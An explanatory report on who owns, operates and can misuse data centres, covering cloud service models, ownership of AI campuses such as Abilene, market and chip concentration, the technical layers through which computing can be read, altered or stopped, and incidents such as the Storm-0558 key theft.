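# Who controls data centres, and how that control can be misused

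## What data centres do and why control of them matters

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and their power, cooling and network connections. Banks keep their ledgers in data centres, governments keep mail and tax records there, and messaging services and AI systems run in them. A fairly small number of firms own or operate the larger sites, so a decision or break-in at one firm can affect many otherwise unrelated organisations. Control of a data centre means the practical ability to affect the computing inside it. Owners, operators, staff, officials, governments and attackers can each have some of that ability, but rarely all of it.

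Most of the floor space holds racks, metal frames stacked with servers, which are computers without screens or keyboards. Some servers do general calculation and others mainly store data. Those that train and run AI models have specialised chips. The industry calls processing capacity "compute", which in AI mainly means the capacity of these chips. Switches and optical fibre connect the servers to each other and to the outside. Electricity comes from the grid, with batteries and usually diesel generators as backup. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the cooling has to run all the time. Cutting the power stops the servers, while cutting the fibre leaves them running but unreachable.

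### Own site, colocation and cloud

An organisation can run its own data centre, buying the machines and employing the people who look after them. It can put its own machines in someone else's data centre and rent the space, power and cooling, which is called colocation. Or it can rent computing over a network from a cloud provider. The largest cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are known as hyperscalers.

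Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, set out the US standards institute's definition of cloud: a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and applications that customers can draw on and release with little or no contact with the provider's staff. They distinguish three service models by how much the customer controls. Set beside an own site and colocation, the models divide control like this:

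| Arrangement | Building and power | Machines | Operating system | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own site | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Colocation | Colocation firm | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Infrastructure as a service (rented servers and storage) | Provider | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Platform as a service (the provider hosts the customer's programs) | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |
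| Software as a service (a finished application, such as web-based email) | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, apart from some settings |

The first column is simplified. The operator is the firm that runs a data centre or the cloud service in it, and it may not own the building. Cloud providers, for example, lease some of their buildings.

Cloud customers, known as tenants, store their data and run their programs on infrastructure they share with others. Software on each physical machine divides it among several tenants and keeps them out of each other's memory, and the provider moves work around as demand changes. Mell and Grance note that customers generally do not know exactly where their computing happens, though they may be able to choose a country, a state or a data centre. Because the provider runs the software that separates tenants, and that software sits underneath all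 of them, the separation does not by itself protect a tenant from the provider.

### Regions, zones and the control plane

Providers group their sites into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area. An availability zone is one or more of a region's sites, built to fail separately from the other zones. AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions, with at least three zones in each region, according to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*. The zones of a region lie up to about 100 km apart. AWS designs them to be far enough apart that a fire or flood in one does not affect the others, but close enough that a program can write the same data in two zones within milliseconds. Zones do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS staggers its software updates between them, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. Staggering the updates is meant to prevent a common-cause failure, in which one event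 disables several systems that should back each other up.

The choice of region also affects which states have jurisdiction, a legal claim to regulate a place, person or company. The country where a server is located has jurisdiction over it, and the country where the provider has its headquarters may have jurisdiction too.

Distance protects against fire but does much less against somebody with the right password, because customers and staff rarely touch the machines. They work through the control plane, the software that creates, configures and deletes cloud resources and grants permission to use them. The data plane does the customers' actual work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them. When a customer orders a server, AWS's control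 plane finds a physical machine with room, assigns a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The server then runs in the data plane.

*Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, by engineers at the bank Capital One, points out that the control plane can fail without stopping servers that are already running. A hijacked control plane is more dangerous than a broken one, because the hijacker can issue a valid order to delete those servers and the system will carry it out as designed. The control plane can also be concentrated in fewer places than the machines it manages. According to BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*, AWS's ordinary commercial cloud keeps the control planes for access permissions and several worldwide services in a single region, often Northern Virginia, even where the matching data planes are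 spread around the world.

Privileged access lets someone administer a system in ways ordinary users can't. A bank's cloud administrators have privileged access to the bank's cloud resources, while some of the cloud provider's engineers have privileged access to the underlying systems those resources run on.

### A card payment, an email and a question to an AI model

Suppose a shopper uses a Visa credit card from Capital One in a shop whose payments are processed by the Dutch company Adyen. (This hypothetical example is based on what each company has published about itself.) The card terminal sends the amount and the card details to Adyen. Adyen (2026) says the core of its platform runs on its own infrastructure, in more than 15 data centres. In June it announced that AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle would supply it with services from September, for jobs such as analysis and meeting local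 storage rules. These cloud providers may handle some transaction data, but core payment processing stays on Adyen's own infrastructure.

Adyen passes the request to Visa, which processed 258 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, or about 700 million a day. Visa's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists four global data centres, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, but does not separate the sites Visa owns from those it leases. Visa sends the request to Capital One, the card's issuer, whose programs check the credit line and approve or decline the request.

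Capital One closed its last data centre in 2020, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and AWS describes the bank as having moved everything to its cloud. So Amazon's machines check the payment using Capital One's rules. The answer returns to the terminal through Visa and Adyen, which Adyen's *Infrastructure* estimates typically takes less than a second. The money moves later. The shop's system usually groups a day's sales together, and the processor then requests the funds from the issuers through the card network, according to the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work*.

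If the shop used Adyen's rival Stripe, which has long run on AWS, the first and last companies in the chain would both depend on Amazon. Neither the shopper nor the shop would notice any difference.

A government email can pass through fewer firms, for example when a ministry buys its email as a finished service from Microsoft. An official writes a message in a browser on the ministry's laptop, and the ministry's network and a telecoms company's lines carry it, encrypted, to Microsoft. Microsoft's servers decrypt the message, scan it, file a copy in the official's mailbox, find the recipient's mail server and send the message there. If the recipient's agency is also a Microsoft customer, the message may never leave Microsoft's equipment. If the agency runs its own mail server, the message goes to that machine, in the agency's building or in a colocation rack. Encryption on the lines keeps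 the telecoms company from reading the message, but the mail servers at either end handle readable text unless the sender encrypted the message itself. The ministry decides who has an account and how long to keep old mail, and Microsoft runs nearly everything else.

A question to an AI model follows a similar route until it reaches the chips. The user's phone sends it, again encrypted, over a telecoms network to the AI company's service, which often runs on rented cloud servers. Programs there check the account, add the company's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and pick a machine with free capacity. That machine may belong to the AI company or to a cloud provider. Its memory holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The machine breaks the text into short fragments, runs them through the weights and produces the reply one fragment at a time.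 The AI company's programs may filter or log the exchange before the reply goes back.

Whose equipment processes a customer's question depends on how the customer buys the service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long run them on chips in Amazon's and Google's data centres. A business can also use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, in which case Amazon receives the question and Anthropic may never see it.

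### The four powers

Whoever controls a machine on one of these routes may be able to read data, alter data or programs, stop a service, or use the machine for their own purposes.

In 2019, a former Amazon cloud worker copied the records of about 100 million people from Capital One's storage at AWS. She also set up servers in victims' accounts to mine cryptocurrency for herself, so she abused both the power to read data and the power to use the computers. A jury convicted her in June 2022, Fortune reported. She had left Amazon years earlier and got in through a badly configured customer system, so the case illustrates customers' mistakes more than Amazon's own reach.

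The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 sent false payment orders from the bank's own systems and altered the software on its payment-messaging server to hide the records of those orders. A provider can also stop a service openly, as AWS did in January 2021 when it suspended the social network Parler and the site went offline.

Someone who has one of these powers does not necessarily have the others. An electrician can shut down a rack but not read the data on it, and a thief with a stolen backup can read a company's files but not interrupt its service. Sometimes one power does lead to another. For example, anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other machines, where the original operator cannot switch it off.

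### How far "command hub" fits

Data centres mostly carry out instructions that others issue. When a Capital One card payment fails for lack of credit, Amazon's machines apply Capital One's rule, and no one at Amazon makes the decision. Someone who seized the building would have the machines, probably with encrypted disks, but not Capital One's authority over its customers' accounts.

Owning the building gives even less control. Equinix, a large colocation firm, treats data on customers' own equipment as the customers' responsibility in its *Privacy Statement*. The company controls the doors, power and cooling, so it can stop a customer's machines, but to read the data on them it would have to get into the equipment and past any passwords and encryption the customer had set. In September 2020, ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, hit some of Equinix's internal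 systems. According to BTW Media, the company believed that its data centres were still operating normally. That was Equinix's own early assessment, but it is what one would expect where office systems and customers' racks are properly separate.

A data centre landlord's position changes when it also rents out the machines, as Equinix did with Equinix Metal. Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model* states that the company provides the physical host and does not access the data. The customer relies on Equinix to act as it says, whereas in plain colocation the customer also has its own hardware and locks. In the reverse arrangement, AWS installs its Outposts equipment in a customer's own building and manages the machines.

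The phrase is more accurate for the control plane. Commands go out from there, and a few people with privileged access can affect thousands of tenants. Some firms also hand over decisions. For example, Visa offers a service that uses AI on its own computers to approve or decline payments on an issuer's behalf when the issuer's systems are down.

### Systems outside the shared clouds

Much important computing does not run in shared clouds. Capital One calls itself the only major US bank to have moved entirely to the public cloud, which implies that its large competitors still keep some systems elsewhere. Central banks often run their own settlement systems. For example, the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain operate T2 on behalf of the whole euro area to settle large euro payments between banks.

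Governments commonly keep classified systems on separate networks with no internet connection. Some classified work runs in commercial providers' clouds, but in ones closed to the public. AWS has run a separate region for top-secret US intelligence work since 2014 and another for secret material since 2017, and Microsoft has built equivalents. They resemble what Mell and Grance call a community cloud, which is infrastructure for the exclusive use of organisations with shared concerns and may be owned and operated by an outside company. The separation keeps out ordinary tenants and the public internet, but a commercial firm still supplies the machines and much of the software, and people with security clearances administer them. All four powers therefore still exist there, though fewer people hold them.

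## Who owns and operates data centres

Up to six kinds of party can share control of a data centre: the site's landowner or investment fund, the building's operator, the cloud provider, the owner of the chips, the tenants and the host state. One company can fill several of these roles, as Amazon does at the sites it owns, but many companies share them at some of the largest AI campuses.

### A campus in Abilene, Texas

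OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, that is part of the Stargate building programme. Stargate is a $500 billion venture involving OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, according to *OpenAI Stargate* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

The land belongs to Lancium, a Texan developer of energy infrastructure. In August 2026 the Russian trade publication ServerNews relayed a report that Nvidia, which designs the chips used on the campus, planned to pay $2 billion for about 20% of Lancium. Under the reported plan, Nvidia would pay another $1 billion if Lancium met conditions such as connecting to the grid (*NVIDIA заплатит до $3 млрд за долю в Lancium*, 2026).

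Crusoe, a data centre developer that began in cryptocurrency mining, financed the buildings through a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2024). The first phase was worth $3.4 billion. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Blue Owl and Primary Digital would supply the capital while Crusoe built and operated the campus. By May 2025 the venture had grown to $15 billion and eight buildings, and JPMorgan Chase had arranged the construction loans, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice by Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis.

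The law firm said that a Fortune 100 hyperscaler had a long lease on the entire campus, but did not name the company. Earlier press reports had named Oracle, according to Data Center Dynamics. That fits Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that the campus had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips and had cost $31.2 billion. The campus gets its electricity from the Texas grid and on-site gas generators, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

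| Role | At Abilene | What the role directly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | The land and some of the energy infrastructure |
| Owner of the buildings | Joint venture of Blue Owl, Primary Digital and Crusoe | The buildings and the lease |
| Building operator | Crusoe | Doors, power and cooling |
| Cloud provider and chip owner | Oracle | The machines and the software that manages them |
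| Tenant | OpenAI | Its models, data and programs |
| Host state | The United States, and Texas within it | Permits, courts and law enforcement |

Financial interests in the campus are largely separate from technical access to its servers. An investor who bought Blue Owl's stake would receive a share of the rent but could not log in to any server. Oracle has a much smaller claim on the real estate, but OpenAI's work runs on Oracle's machines. Crusoe could cut the power to those machines, though that would break its contract with the company that leases the whole campus.

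Other AI campuses divide the roles differently. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns the chips in Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the users include SpaceXAI itself and three other AI companies, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. Anthropic therefore runs some of its work on a direct competitor's hardware. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI holds this lease itself, as Oracle does in Abilene.

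### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Nearly all the companies at the Abilene site are American, as is the host state. Elsewhere, foreign companies often operate the data centres. This matters because some states, including the US and China, have laws that apply to their own companies' operations abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often the operator is foreign. They collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment.

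The researchers first asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They followed the results to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and searched by hand where Perplexity found nothing clear. They then recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries manually. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

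Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment as a proxy for compute. Without some weighting, a small government server room would count as much as a billion-dollar campus. The choice makes a large difference to the results:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
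| Chinese, including within China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US firms operated fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the total value. US firms were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese firms were in eight. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator.

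The proxy is rough because a dollar buys more building where labour is cheap, and large buyers get discounts on chips. Some entries cover several sites, and many projects never published an investment figure. The search question may also have biased the sample, since it was about sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies and could easily have missed an ordinary commercial site run by a local firm.

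The biggest gap in the data is that the researchers found no operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the investment. Some of these projects were still being planned. The US share of investment rises to about 75% if projects with no known operator are excluded. The data probably undercount China, because less information about its projects is public. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current boom in AI data centre construction.

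Richardson and colleagues state that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment. That figure appears to add the US and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share is Chinese firms operating in China. Counting only Chinese firms' projects abroad, which made up 1% of investment, lowers the foreign-operated share to about 49%.

They also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government might claim jurisdiction over. They assume that 54% of capacity is in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. Using the AI share of 56% instead gives 80%. They count every unidentified operator as non-American. If US firms also ran three-quarters of the investment by unidentified operators, the 76% would rise to nearly 90%. However, the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, in which American companies are probably over-represented. The estimate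 supports the view that US jurisdiction extends well beyond US territory, but it is too uncertain to give a precise percentage. A legal claim is also weaker than control, since the host state can resist it and the company may not cooperate.

### Cloud market shares

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group data in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each and SpaceX had 3%. The AI cloud provider CoreWeave, the software company Salesforce and Anthropic had 2% each, and twelve more companies had about 1% each.

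The cloud market is only moderately concentrated by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure that adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The three largest cloud providers contribute 676, 361 and 256 points, and the other 18 add 65, for a total of 1,358. The smaller firms that share the last 10% of the market could add at most about 10 points, and rounding in the three largest shares could move the total by about 60 points either way. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800.

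The index has also fallen. The three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which would give them a combined 1,410 points. Their combined share hardly changed over the year. Most of the index's fall came from Google catching up with Amazon, which does little to reduce customers' dependence on the three companies.

The index is an incomplete measure of control because it counts sellers, and several of them use each other's machines. It lists Anthropic as a separate company with 2% of the market, although most of Anthropic's computing runs on hardware owned by Amazon, Google and other providers. Similarly, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a customer may have several AI models to choose from that all depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier.

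The company-level index also does not account for nationality. Thirteen of the 21 listed companies have their headquarters in the United States, with a combined share of about 79%. Chinese companies have about 10%. Treating each country as a single firm raises the index above 6,300. This country-level figure is more relevant to a government worried about orders from Washington, while the company-level figure is more relevant to a business worried about price increases.

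Market share also doesn't measure how hard it is for customers to leave a provider. A bank that has spent years building its systems around AWS cannot quickly switch to Google. The figures also cover only services that customers pay for. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* defines the market as rented infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds, so Meta, which has enormous data centres but no cloud division, is not among the 21 companies.

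### Who owns the AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equal to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in chips Google designed itself. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

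These five chip owners contribute about 1,240 points to a concentration index. If no other owner was larger than Oracle, the full index would be below 1,400, close to the figure for cloud revenue. Four of the five are also among the five largest cloud providers.

Epoch AI built the estimates from chip makers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' figures. It attributes ownership informally, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. When a technology company shares a site with outside investors, Epoch may credit all the chips to the technology company. Chips rented to an AI developer count as the cloud provider's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own only a small part of the compute they use, hardly appear as owners. The H100-equivalent measures peak speed, and real performance depends on the task.

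The stock of chips is also growing so fast that the shares may have shifted. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch's list of large AI data centres included more than 60 sites, operating or under construction. Their capacity equalled that of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the roughly 20 million implied by the figures for the end of 2025.

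Only three of the sites on that list were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. The smuggling is probably substantial, but Epoch doubts that it amounts to the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Huawei publishes no chip count for it, so Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated one from satellite images for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred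 colours around the fans suggested that buildings were in use, though one of the four had not yet shown any sign of activity.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to infer which chips the buildings probably held. Their estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even the top of that range is a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2. Later in November, Epoch estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%.

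Horinger has less computing power than Abilene but a shorter ownership chain. Huawei designs the chips and builds the data centre, work that Nvidia, Crusoe and Oracle divide between them in Texas. A customer at Horinger therefore depends on fewer companies, and more heavily on each.

### Britain's public sector

Britain is a large customer of cloud companies headquartered abroad. In the financial year 2023/24, 95% of its central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud services, according to a Computer Weekly analysis reported by Stan (2026) in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*. The figure was 99% of more than 1,100 organisations when software that runs on those clouds was included. Of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to the hyperscalers or their resellers.

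The 95% figure counts customers, so a council that rents one server for testing counts the same as a department that runs its main systems on Azure. It shows how widespread the dependence is, but very little about how deep it is. The spending is better evidence of depth, though it does not distinguish a service that a hospital needs every minute from one that could be down for a week. Stan notes that Britain's competition regulator found that AWS and Microsoft had entrenched market power, but it chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

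### Global Switch in Sydney and London

Governments have also worried about who owns the building. In December 2016 the British investors David and Simon Reuben sold 49% of Global Switch, a London-based colocation firm, to a Chinese consortium for £2.4 billion. Australia's Department of Defence was already a customer at its Ultimo site in central Sydney.

In 2017 the department announced that it would move its data out when its lease ended in 2020, and said the data was secure in the meantime. Chinese investors later acquired a majority of Global Switch, but the department extended its stay to 2025, saying it had already moved its most sensitive material. In 2024 Global Switch agreed to sell its Australian business to HMC Capital, an Australian investment firm, for about A$1.9 billion.

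A more serious allegation emerged in the British dispute in October 2025, when Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, claimed that China had obtained large amounts of secret government material through a compromised network. Some press reports tied the claim to the Chinese purchase of Global Switch, which has large sites in London's Docklands. The Cabinet Office denied that the systems used to transfer the most sensitive government information had been compromised. Ciaran Martin, who led the National Cyber Security Centre at the time of the alleged breach, also rejected the claim.

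The Cabinet Office's denial covers only the most sensitive systems. But no public evidence shows that Global Switch's owners read government data in either country, and, as at Equinix, owning the building would not by itself have let them do so. The new owners did acquire the right to choose the managers, who hire the guards and engineers with access to the building.

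## Who can read, change or stop what runs inside

The guards and engineers at a site such as Global Switch's work at the lowest layer, the building and its power. The layers above it are the servers' built-in software, the software that divides each machine among tenants, the storage and its encryption keys, the network, and the control plane. Different people administer each layer, and someone with full rights in one may have none in the next. Most layers use login systems to control who can give commands, so whoever controls logins can often skip the layers below.

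### Building, power and cooling

The operator's facilities staff and their contractors run the building. AWS controls physical access at the perimeter and entrance of its data centres, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. Anyone who reaches the racks can unplug a server or carry off a disk. Someone may also be able to stop a site remotely, because staff now run much of the power and cooling equipment over a network.

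A building management system is the software staff use to watch and adjust cooling, power and fire protection. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) are the backup batteries, and power distribution units feed electricity to the racks. A single rack can give off more than 29 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling stops, servers can overheat within minutes and shut themselves down to avoid damage.

Researchers at the security firm Claroty found flaws in Vertiv's network cards for uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) and in a widely used cooling controller made by Trane. An attacker could have got past the login on either product and run programs on it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*. An attacker who controlled the Vertiv cards could have made the UPSs cut power to everything they feed. Facilities Dive reported that this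 could affect an entire data centre. Vertiv and Trane have since fixed the flaws, but each operator has to install the updates.

Claroty's *State of CPS Security* looks at how easily an attacker could reach such equipment. (CPS stands for "cyber-physical systems", or computers that control physical equipment.) The firm examined more than 750,000 devices in some of the world's largest data centres. Of the 174,577 that handle power, cooling and similar functions, only 993 (about 0.6%) were directly exposed to the internet, but 18% were one connection away from a system with risky links to the internet. That share was 41% for power distribution units and 33% for cooling systems.

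An attacker who gets inside might meet little resistance. Claroty found that 88% of building management systems used insecure protocols, most often BACnet, which typically has no encryption and no check on who sends a command. Backup equipment often has the same weaknesses as the equipment it backs up, so a second power unit of the same model may protect against a blown fuse but not against an attacker. Claroty counted exposures, not break-ins, and it sells protection for this kind of equipment. A device one connection away from a risky system is safe if the attacker can't take over that system or get past the filters in between.

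*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by the security company TrendAI, reports 6,300 building and industrial control devices open to the internet within a kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. This number is more alarming but is weaker evidence, because TrendAI located the devices by their internet addresses, which often point to a city centre or a telecoms company's office. The 6,300 devices shared just 82 locations, and TrendAI acknowledges that it can't link them to particular buildings. Many could be in ordinary offices. The same problem weakens its finding that newer data centres have more exposed devices nearby.

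According to the US National Academies, Russian government hackers broke into the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) system at a communications centre before attacking Ukraine's power grid in 2015, so that they could block communications afterwards. In April 2026 the Russian hacking group Killnet claimed to have access to 120,000 UPSs after attacking a French data centre and a supplier of backup power. The security company Claroty repeats this claim from another security company, Vecert, but the only evidence Claroty shows is the attackers' own screenshots.

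Controlling a data centre's power and cooling mostly gives someone the ability to stop a service. A tenant would notice the outage at once but would need the operator's help to tell sabotage from a broken pump.

### Firmware and the management network

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Staff use it to remotely restart the server, reinstall its operating system or check its temperature, even when the main system has crashed. It normally connects to a separate management network that tenants can't reach. Cloud providers' hardware engineers administer these controllers, while colocation customers usually administer their own.

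The controller runs on its own firmware, the software built into a device. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that this firmware is outside the operating system's control but has full access to the server's resources. An intruder there could exercise all four powers, and security software on the server would not detect this. The tenant might notice an unexplained restart.

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller software made by AMI, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. It received the maximum severity score of 10. In June CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing doesn't show that anyone had used the flaw against a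 large cloud provider.

### The software that divides a machine

A hypervisor is the software that keeps tenants apart on a shared machine. Anyone with full control of it can read or change a tenant's memory, pause the tenant's programs or run others. They can read the memory without leaving any trace that the tenant can see.

The provider's engineers administer the hypervisor, but how much they can access depends on its design. AWS says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access, while its own Nitro System limits them to a set of commands that cannot reach customer data. Nitro has no equivalent of the "root" account that has full control on most servers. It also moves storage and networking work onto dedicated hardware, which leaves less for the hypervisor to do. AWS says that outside firms, including the security consultancy NCC Group, have validated the approach.

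This design protects a tenant from a curious or corrupt engineer who uses the normal tools. AWS writes and updates the software, so the tenant still has to trust the company's process for approving changes.

### Storage and encryption keys

Large cloud providers generally encrypt stored data, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. Storage engineers run the disks, while a separate service holds the keys and decrypts data for people and programs that have permission. A spy would therefore gain more from that permission than from the disk. If the customer holds the key, the provider no longer controls that permission, at least for stored data.

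Someone with the right permissions can also alter files or delete the key. Deleting the key can do more lasting harm than switching off the servers, because the data stay unreadable even while the servers are running. A tenant that logs the use of its keys may spot an unfamiliar user, but would probably never learn that someone had copied an encrypted disk.

### Network names and routing

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as a bank's web address into a numerical address. Routers then send traffic towards that address along routes that networks announce to each other. A tenant's staff usually manage its public names through a registrar or cloud provider, while telecoms companies and cloud providers manage the routes.

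Changing a name or a route can make a service unreachable while its servers are working normally. A faulty name record inside Amazon's network set off the company's outage in October 2025. An attacker can also use such a change to redirect users to an impostor. Encryption limits what the impostor can read or change, because browsers check for a certificate showing that the site controls its name. However, someone who has taken over the name can often obtain a new certificate. The tenant may see its traffic fall, and it can check its public names and routes from outside.

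### The control plane

Through the control plane, a tenant's administrators can have all four powers over that tenant's resources, and the provider's engineers can have them more widely. An administrator can copy a disk, replace a program, delete a server or start new servers for private use, as the Capital One intruder did to mine cryptocurrency.

The tenant can see most of these orders in an activity log, and new servers on the bill. But a malicious order can look like routine maintenance, and the log may not show actions that the provider's staff take on the systems beneath the tenant's account.

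| Layer | Who normally administers it | Powers it gives | What a tenant could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Operator's facilities staff and contractors | Stopping; stealing disks, which are usually encrypted | An outage, but not its cause |
| Firmware and management network | Provider's hardware engineers, or the customer in colocation | Potentially all four | Perhaps an unexplained restart |
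| Hypervisor | Provider's engineers | All four with full access; fewer in restricted designs such as Nitro | A stoppage or slowdown, but probably not reading |
| Storage and encryption keys | Provider's storage engineers; provider and tenant both set key permissions | Reading, altering and stopping | Missing data, or unfamiliar entries in key logs |
| Network names and routing | Tenant's staff, registrars, telecoms companies and the provider | Stopping; reading and altering if encryption fails | Lost traffic or changed records |
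| Control plane | Tenant's administrators for their own resources; provider's engineers for the whole | All four | Log entries and unexpected charges |
| Identity and login | Tenant's administrators for accounts; provider for its signing keys | Whatever the impersonated user can do, up to all four | A login that looks normal, if the log shows it |

### Why identity sits above the rest

The identity layer, listed last in the table, controls access to nearly every other layer, because their administrators log in remotely. Microsoft's login service for organisations is called Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. It checks a user's password and any second proof of identity, then issues a token, a short digital pass that identifies the user. The mail server accepts the token, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again.

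A digital signature protects the token from forgery. The login service has a private key, *k*, and the mail server has the matching public key, *p*. For a token with contents *m*, the service computes a signature:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

The mail server then computes Verify(*p*, *m*, *s*), which returns valid or invalid. A valid result shows that someone used *k* to sign exactly these contents, but not who did. A thief who has copied *k* can write an ambassador's name into *m* and produce a signature as valid as Microsoft's. The ambassador's password and second proof of identity don't prevent this, because the login service checks them before it signs a token, and the thief bypasses the login service.

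The damage from a stolen signing key depends on how many systems accept it. Microsoft has investigated several cases in which attackers stole a signing certificate from a customer's own login server and could then sign in as any of that customer's users. A stolen key belonging to the cloud provider can expose many customers at once. Even that key can't open files encrypted with a separate key that the login system doesn't control, or keep a server running after someone cuts its power.

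### The Microsoft key stolen before 2023

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using forged tokens to read mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

The group, which the board describes as affiliated with the Chinese government, got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The first State Department accounts affected included those of staff preparing for the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing that June.

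Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after this process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning about old keys that were still valid.

The key should have worked only on consumer email. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, because customers wanted a single place to find them. It hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart, so Exchange Online accepted a token for a government mailbox that was signed with a consumer key. This flaw let the group use the key to get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes the group chose relatively few targets to avoid detection.

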